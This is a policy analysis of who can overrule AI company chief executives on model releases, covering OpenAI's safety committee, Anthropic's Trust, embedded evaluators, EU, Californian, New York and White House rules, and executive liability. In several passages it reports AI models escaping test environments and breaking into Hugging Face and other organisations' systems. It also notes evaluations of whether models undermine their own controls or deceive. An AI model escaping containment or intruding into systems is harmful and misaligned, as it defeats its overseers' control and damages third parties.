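The proposal borrows from industries where the rules cover work inside the laboratory as well as what leaves it. Stix and colleagues looked most closely at dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where mistakes can spread quickly and may be impossible to reverse. They also examined more than 20 existing and proposed US and EU legal texts and found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them. A company may therefore be wrong to assume that the law does not cover its internal use,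 although courts and regulators could adopt a narrower reading.

A board overseeing internal use would fill a gap, since internal use has no launch day when everyone expects a decision. Staff might try a model on a few tasks, find it helpful, and gradually give it access to more of the company's systems. A board could require approval at set points, such as before a model is allowed to change the code that trains other models.

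An internal board would face the same difficulties as the bodies that advise on public releases, and some would be worse. Its members would be asking colleagues to stop using a tool that makes their own work faster. If the chief executive appointed them and could ignore their advice, they would have little more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Customers and outside researchers often discover problems after a public release, but they cannot test a model that never leaves the company. The board would therefore need members the chief executive cannot easily remove and a way to take objections to someone outside management.

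## Who can overrule an AI company's chief executive?

A company's directors can overrule and, as a last resort, dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back as chief executive five days after his dismissal, with a new board.

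The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run OpenAI without its staff. Dismissal is also too drastic for disputes over a single release, since a director who thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing is unlikely to fire the chief executive over it. A power to hold back one release is easier to use, and OpenAI later gave one to a committee of its board.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

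OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving a team that worked on the safety of future AI systems. Jan Leike, one of that team's leaders, had left, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), chief executive Sam Altman would lead the committee, joined by fellow directors Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee would first spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, for which Altman was already responsible as chief executive, and then make recommendations to the full board.

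In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt the committee without Altman or Taylor. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined them. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee can, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns.

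That wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the other directors disagreed. Altman had rejoined the board by then, so if the committee needed the full board's support, he would have had a vote on whether to delay his own launch.

### What the attorneys general added

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit still controls the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments.

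*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out the main powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore stop a release that the chief executive has properly approved after advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

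The committee can also act on more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only catastrophes, but Kolter said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Fortune's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board. He isn't a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI could previously have weakened the committee without telling anyone, but it must now tell the California Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority (California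 Attorney General, 2025). A state court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the agreement.

The nonprofit also appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the overlap between the two boards weakens this power. In September 2026 everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring. The directors would be removing themselves or close colleagues. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so by September.

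### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

OpenAI's safety committee has asked for delays, according to Kolter's testimony in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

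Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. But as Not For Private Gain quotes it, the testimony does not identify the delayed models or explain why they were delayed, and the groups say those details are still missing. Kolter also described the delays as requests. If OpenAI's managers agreed to every request, it is still unknown what would happen if they refused one.

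Other delays may be unrelated to the committee. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. There is no public sign that the committee ordered the delay or that anyone overruled Altman, who was calling for the industry to slow down.

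A power over releases also does little to prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have asked how OpenAI contained its tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether managers had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

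### A veto or a required consent

A committee with a veto can stop a release, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If a release requires the committee's consent, it can't go ahead until the committee approves it. NASA's technical authorities and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both have this power of consent.

OpenAI's committee may have both a veto and a right of consent. The California memorandum confirms that the committee can halt a release. It also provides for an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which seems to mean the company needs the committee's consent before it acts. But OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right or explained which actions count as safety and security, so outsiders can't tell whether a launch would have to wait if the committee said nothing.

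According to Kolter's testimony, the committee's requests for more data caused delays. If the committee had only a veto, those requests would delay a launch only if managers chose to wait. OpenAI therefore seems to treat the committee's review, at least in practice, as something that must be finished before a launch.

The same events can lead to opposite results depending on whether a safety committee can veto a release or must approve it first. Suppose a company briefs its four-member safety committee two days before a planned model launch, and the committee needs three votes either to veto the release or to approve it.

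| Time | What happens | If the committee has a veto | If its consent is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Managers present the test results | Launch stays on schedule | Launch needs three votes in favour |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | The chair notices that the tests used an earlier version of the model, and asks for new ones | Launch stays on schedule | Launch still needs three votes |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | Two members want to wait, one is undecided and one is on a long flight | Two votes are too few for a veto | Nobody has voted to approve |
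| Thursday, 10:00 | The new tests are still running | The model launches | The launch waits |
| Friday, 15:00 | The new tests show that users can easily get around a safeguard | The public has had the model for 29 hours | The company can repair the safeguard before launch |

The rule would have made no difference if three members had made up their minds on Tuesday. It matters when a committee is undecided, as one with only two days to read the evidence often will be. Under the veto, the company could still withdraw the model on Friday, but it could not undo what people had already done with it. Withdrawal would achieve even less if the company had let users download the model.

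The rules also affect when managers have reason to share information. If a launch can proceed unless the committee vetoes it, a manager may gain by briefing the committee late, because unanswered questions don't stop the launch, whereas a manager who needs the committee's consent has good reason to start early.

Under required consent, the same absent and undecided directors could also hold up an update that repairs a dangerous security flaw. A company would probably need an exception for urgent fixes, and it would have to be narrow. A rule that treats two days of silence as approval is not equivalent to required consent, though it may look similar. Under that rule, the model in the example would have launched on Thursday at 10:00.

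A committee with only a veto can get some of the same protection by announcing that it will block any release it learns of less than, say, ten days in advance. The members then make the difficult decision once, before any particular launch is at stake.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and could elect and remove a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

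Choosing directors gives the trustees a good deal of influence over Anthropic's long-term behavior, but little over an imminent launch. If the trustees learned that the chief executive planned to release a model in two days, and they thought this was reckless, they could ask the directors they elected to intervene. A majority of the board could then instruct the chief executive to wait. But the trustees cannot tell a director how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company rather than to whoever elected them.

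If the directors declined to act, the trustees could replace some of them. Finding suitable replacements would probably take weeks, and the new directors would then need to study the evidence. By that time the model would be in use. The threat of replacement may still make directors and the chief executive more careful, although this is hard to observe from outside.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need the Trust's consent only when a Risk Report relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. In that case, the Trust could block approval by not responding.

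OpenAI's committee has more immediate power over a release than Anthropic's trustees. But the trustees are better placed to replace a board that repeatedly makes bad decisions, because they are not voting on their own seats.

### Outside evaluators with desks inside

Outside evaluators could give directors and trustees information that does not come from managers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

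Outside specialists had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses harm during training or internal use and reveals little about whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself. The Hugging Face attack still supports the argument, because it happened during development and so could not have been prevented by testing the finished model.

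Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

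METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such a check can produce. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, which makes it harder to hide an awkward conclusion.

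The review shows that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, at least on a secondary point. It appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed, so it could improve the next risk assessment but came too late to affect a decision made in July.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

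Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their plan to examine training, testing and internal use. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers need to know if an evaluator found nothing wrong after seeing only part of the evidence.

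Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, has a smaller task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to review the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This review helps anyone who relies on the test results, including the Safety and Security Committee.

These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had described. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its voluntary commitments under the White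 House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

A month before the Anthropic arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, since METR has no legal power like a bank supervisor's and is there because Anthropic invited it. But the arrangement is not meaningless, because outsiders learned something from METR's November review that they would not have learned from Anthropic's own report.

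An evaluator who finds a serious flaw the day before a launch can warn the company and later tell the public, but only a manager or director can call off the launch. Evaluators could help a board committee most by reporting to it directly. In the earlier example, someone inside the company might have told the chair on Monday that the tests covered the wrong version.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

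OpenAI created its committee voluntarily, and most of the committee's protections now come from agreements with two states. Fan and Nguyen propose that US states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. The committee would have three members, all of them independent directors and experts in AI safety. Companies could recruit them from universities, AI laboratories and business.

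Fan and Nguyen model their proposed safety committee on the audit committee. Under US rules, public companies are already expected to have board committees for audit, pay and the nomination of directors, and to disclose any members who are not independent. An audit committee oversees the company's financial statements and handles complaints about accounting. The safety committee would have similar duties for safety audits and for the problem of controlling very capable AI. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

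The departures of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024, which have been cited as evidence that voluntary structures fail, show that people with relevant expertise had lost confidence in the company's leaders. They don't show that a committee would have changed anything, and OpenAI had a committee when the Hugging Face attack happened. A law would also need to specify whether a release requires the committee's consent. Otherwise, a company could comply by appointing three excellent experts and briefing them two days before each launch.

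Directors may also lack the time to do the job. The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. Without staff, part-time members cannot examine much of what hundreds of engineers produce. The California agreement entitles the nonprofit to reasonable help from the company's employees, free of charge. But employees who report to the chief executive are in an awkward position when a committee asks them to find fault with the chief executive's plans.

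Expertise is also a problem. When OpenAI rebuilt its committee, it appointed one machine learning professor, Kolter, alongside a technology entrepreneur, a general and a former corporate lawyer. The general's knowledge of security is useful, but members who cannot judge a technical test for themselves may have to rely on Kolter or on the managers they oversee. Fan and Nguyen's requirement that every member be an expert would address this, but it might leave nobody who knows how to run an investigation or question a budget.

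It would also make independence harder, because many of the leading experts on advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, own shares in them, or hope to work for them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of candidates, which would give investors' representatives some influence over the list. Business ties can matter even for directors from other fields. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed as directors David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

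Under Britain's nuclear rules, anyone who receives more than a committee fee from the operator does not count as independent. An AI company could adopt the same test and give the committee its own staff and budget. Directors' lack of time is harder to solve, because a director who gave up other work to do the job properly would depend on the fee, creating a new conflict of interest.

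## What do governments ask of AI companies' leaders?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly chose for themselves who approves a release. Governments have begun to add requirements, but the main laws on advanced AI, unlike aviation law, do not require a company to name one executive who answers for safety. The company pays any penalties these laws set.

| Instrument | Date of effect | Must a named person or body answer for safety? | Who can be penalised, and how much |
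|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Under the code, a board committee and particular senior executives | The company: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No, each company describes its own governance | The company: $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No, each company describes its own governance | The company: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
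| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | An independent committee of the board | Nobody |

### Europe's four jobs

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other means. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

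That chapter splits responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. It also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient, much as the CAA's guidance does for British airlines.

| Job | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Owning the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
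| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive who does not run it, such as a chief risk officer |
| Giving assurance that the system works | An internal audit head or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

In aviation's model, the accountable executive answers for both profits and safety, which is a weakness. The code addresses this by separating the risk owner from the risk monitor, so a head of research who wants to launch a model does not also monitor its risks. But the code gives the chief executive no specific job, and no single person answers for the result, so the executives could blame one another after an accident.

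Companies that sign the code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company can choose who makes that judgement. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework, so the regulator may know more than the public about who decides.

The European Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. A public body in the EU can therefore overrule a chief executive's decision to release a model.

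### California and New York

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) puts its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure staff follow the framework. The law lets the company choose who makes the final decision.

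Once a company has published a framework, California can penalise the company for breaking it. If a framework requires two executives to approve each release and the chief executive goes ahead with only one approval, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for what would otherwise have been an internal matter. This gives some legal force to whatever arrangement a company picks, but it also gives the company a reason to describe the arrangement vaguely.

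SB 53 also makes it harder for leaders to remain unaware of employees' safety concerns. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the employee accused of wrongdoing.

New York came closer to requiring companies to name a responsible person. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, with much lower penalties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California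 normally allows 15 days.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A chief executive would notice the European fine, but the American fines matter mainly for the publicity and the records a court case might uncover.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

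The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a short accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote at a company event that day.

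The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
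3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

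The accord set no dates. An administration task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, took up the work and formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It met the companies on 3 December, and the White House published deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

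| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

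The December list of companies has SpaceX, xAI's parent, in place of xAI.

The last deadline, for the committee to meet, is the weakest. The companies "will aim" to meet it, whereas they "committed" to having the minimum standards, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Yet the committee is the only one of the four layers whose members could normally overrule a chief executive. The auditors' deadline is also less demanding than it looks because, as Stan points out, there is no date by which they must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first findings after several more releases.

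The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saw it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

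None of the four commitments gives anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but a company could release a model in February and fix it in April. The accord also does not require a company to name the executive who is accountable for a missed deadline.

How much this matters depends on the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so the accord adds little there. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so members of an independent committee would owe their seats to the person whose decisions they were reviewing.

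A signatory could make parts of the accord enforceable by writing them into its Californian framework, because SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework. The signatory is not obliged to do this, and its lawyers would probably advise against it.

The administration also has a voluntary arrangement for reviewing models before release. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed that developers could give the government certain models for up to 30 days before launch (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A mixed group of officials would review the model, and the company's own staff would have limited access to it in the meantime. Most rules on release do not cover such internal use. Because the administration has kept the framework private, outsiders cannot tell what happens if officials find a serious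 danger on day 29 and the company wants to launch on day 31.

### Bills and recommendations

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would replace some of these promises with legal duties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view, rather than national security officials.

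The bill has moved slowly. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in late August one House member was still pressing for a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. After the Hugging Face attack, he wanted to add rules on containing models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

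The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state law. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years. If a final law did the same, companies might have a federal auditor but no longer face California's penalty for breaking their own frameworks.

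Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out what one should contain. It identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Two of the gaps are that the government has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model and that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. The committee also found the arrangements for liability and redress inadequate and suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

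The committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. A chief executive would then decide within limits set by others, as an airline's accountable executive does. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive or a delegate accepts the residual risk of a catastrophe. At present, Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models, and it cannot make a company act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

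A British power to stop the release of a model would have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. Britain could keep a model from British customers, but people elsewhere could still use it.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital that buys an AI tool usually knows less about the tool's flaws than the company that trained it. Moving liability back to the developer would give its executives a stronger reason to care about those flaws, but the company would still pay, rather than the executives themselves.

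Parliament has gone further before, in the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. That manager can face prosecution for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as giving false answers. This narrow liability covers honesty with the regulator but not the safety of the product.

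### The case for personal liability

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that the law should hold AI executives personally responsible if they knowingly endanger the public. He says AI leaders can make billions from a decision and lose nothing personally if it endangers other people, while a fine on the company is "just another line item". Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and invests in Anthropic and xAI.

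He also argues that leaders behave differently when they are personally exposed. They worry about what the company's testing checklist leaves out, make sure that bad news arrives early, and become more willing to delay a launch. This would address the problem of warnings being filtered before they reach a chief executive. His evidence is thin, since it comes from his own experience of running one company, but he is an investor in two frontier developers and would not obviously gain from stricter law.

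Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

US food and drug law is tougher than this proposal. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The company had about 36,000 employees, and Park had delegated sanitation to others. The Court held that an executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation could be guilty even if he took no part in it, unless he had been powerless to prevent it. As in aviation, responsibility followed from control over the operation, but Park also received a personal penalty, a $250 fine.

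### The replies

A company threatened with prosecution may blame someone who didn't make the decision. If a law punished "the executive responsible for safety", for example, a company could give that title to a safety officer with 40 staff and no power to delay a launch. The chief executive, who set the launch date, would then escape prosecution. Convicting the safety officer might also end the search for causes too early, leaving problems such as an unfunded testing process unfixed. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by borrowing the FAA's tests, so that only someone who controls the money and staff can be held liable.

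The threat of punishment may also discourage people from writing things down. If liability depends on what executives knew, they are safer not receiving warnings, although Tsetis expects executives who face liability to demand bad news early. Staff might raise concerns by telephone, or send them through lawyers in the hope of keeping them confidential, which would leave accident investigators without the records they need. California's quarterly reports to officers and directors reduce this risk because leaders receive warnings whether or not they ask for them. Punishing concealment more heavily than bad judgement would also help.

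The legal risk may lead capable people to refuse the job, and this seems more of a concern for safety officers than for chief executives. A founder with shares worth billions has a large reward to offset the risk, and companies often insure their executives and cover their legal costs. A salaried expert, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, has much less to gain. If every approval could lead to a prosecution, experts might leave approvals to people who understand the tests less well. Because nobody prosecutes an executive for a delay, experts might also refuse useful releases, including repairs.

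The hardest objection to answer is that it may be difficult to prove what a chief executive knew. Suppose a 90-page test report mentions on page 61 that 3 of 200 testers got round a safeguard against biological misuse. A two-page summary calls this a "minor residual issue", and the chief executive approves the release after reading only the summary. A prosecutor would have to show that the chief executive knew of the danger, even though the summary described it as minor.

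Even an executive who read page 61 could claim to have judged the risk acceptable in good faith, because experts often disagree about such risks. When METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 over an early warning threshold, for example, a court would have struggled to find either view dishonest.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The reported conduct is close to what Tsetis wants to punish, but to hold one person liable, a court would need to establish who received which warning, how specific it was, and whether that person could have acted on it.

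Company procedures affect how easy this would be. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive each Risk Report together with reviewers' criticisms, which leaves a record of what they were given. A prosecutor investigating a Google DeepMind release would first have to find out who sat on the unnamed "governance function".

Financial law offers one way round the problem. Since 2002, chief executives of US public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years. An AI law could similarly require the chief executive to sign a statement before each major release, confirming that they had read the safety advisers' objections and listing the risks they accepted. A prosecutor could then compare the statement with the advisers' own records. This would make lying much easier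 to punish than poor judgement, which is probably right when experts still disagree about the risks. It would not catch a chief executive who signed in good faith because neither they nor the advisers had heard the warning.

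## What did investigators find where senior leaders ran safety committees?

After an accident, investigators often try to establish which warnings reached a company's leaders and how they responded. Their findings on Boeing, BP, Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, a driverless taxi company, show how senior oversight of safety worked. None of the four cases shows clearly how well a safety review board chaired by the chief executive works, because each company arranged its oversight differently.

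| Company and accident | Managers' arrangements for safety | Chief executive's role |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, loss of a door plug in flight, 2024 | Safety review boards led by the chief engineer and the heads of business units | Accountable executive |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010 | A Group Operational Risk Committee | Unclear from the official description of the committee |
| Uber, death of a pedestrian, 2018 | No safety division or dedicated safety manager | No company document assigned safety roles to anyone |
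| Cruise, dragging of a pedestrian, 2023 | Crisis and senior leadership teams ran the response | Decided what the media could see |

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing changed how its directors and managers oversaw safety. On 25 September 2019, Boeing (2019) announced that its board had set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. A retired admiral with a background in nuclear submarines chaired the committee, and its members included the head of an electricity company and a former head of an airline.

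In a second announcement five days later, Boeing (2019) said it had expanded its safety review boards and that its chief engineer and the chief executives of its business units now led them. A new safety organisation would oversee the boards and investigate claims that managers had put undue pressure on staff. Its head would report to both the chief engineer and the directors' committee, which provided a way to bypass a manager who wanted to hide a problem.

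Boeing's overall chief executive became the accountable executive. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022), the presidents of all the business units, the chief engineer and staff from the FAA, Boeing's regulator, attended weekly reviews of every actual or potential safety report. These reviews were far more frequent than the quarterly meetings in ECAST's example of a large airline. The FAA formally accepted the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft division in December 2020 and judged in July 2021 that the system was operating as intended.

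James Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, was not sure the changes would work. He told FlightGlobal in 2019 that the question was whether action would follow.

In February 2024, an expert panel delivered an independent review that Congress had ordered. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

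Much of the disconnect came from how staff reported problems. Boeing had a confidential online channel called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was really anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. Managers also did not consistently enter them into the safety management system, so a weekly review of every safety report could miss many concerns. A manager could also be assigned to investigate a complaint from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to complain at all.

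Pilots' expert opinions also did not reach the highest-level decision meetings directly or consistently when no pilot had a seat there. Some interviewees thought that whether anyone listened to pilots depended on who held the executive posts at the time.

The panel also found that Boeing kept its new safety management system apart from its older safety work, which staff often called "Safety Review Board" activities. Employees said the new system was not supposed to disrupt the old one. As a result, the review boards that senior executives led were partly separate from the system the chief executive was accountable for. The panel could not tell which safety measures belonged to which system, and it found that few employees knew what the measures were for.

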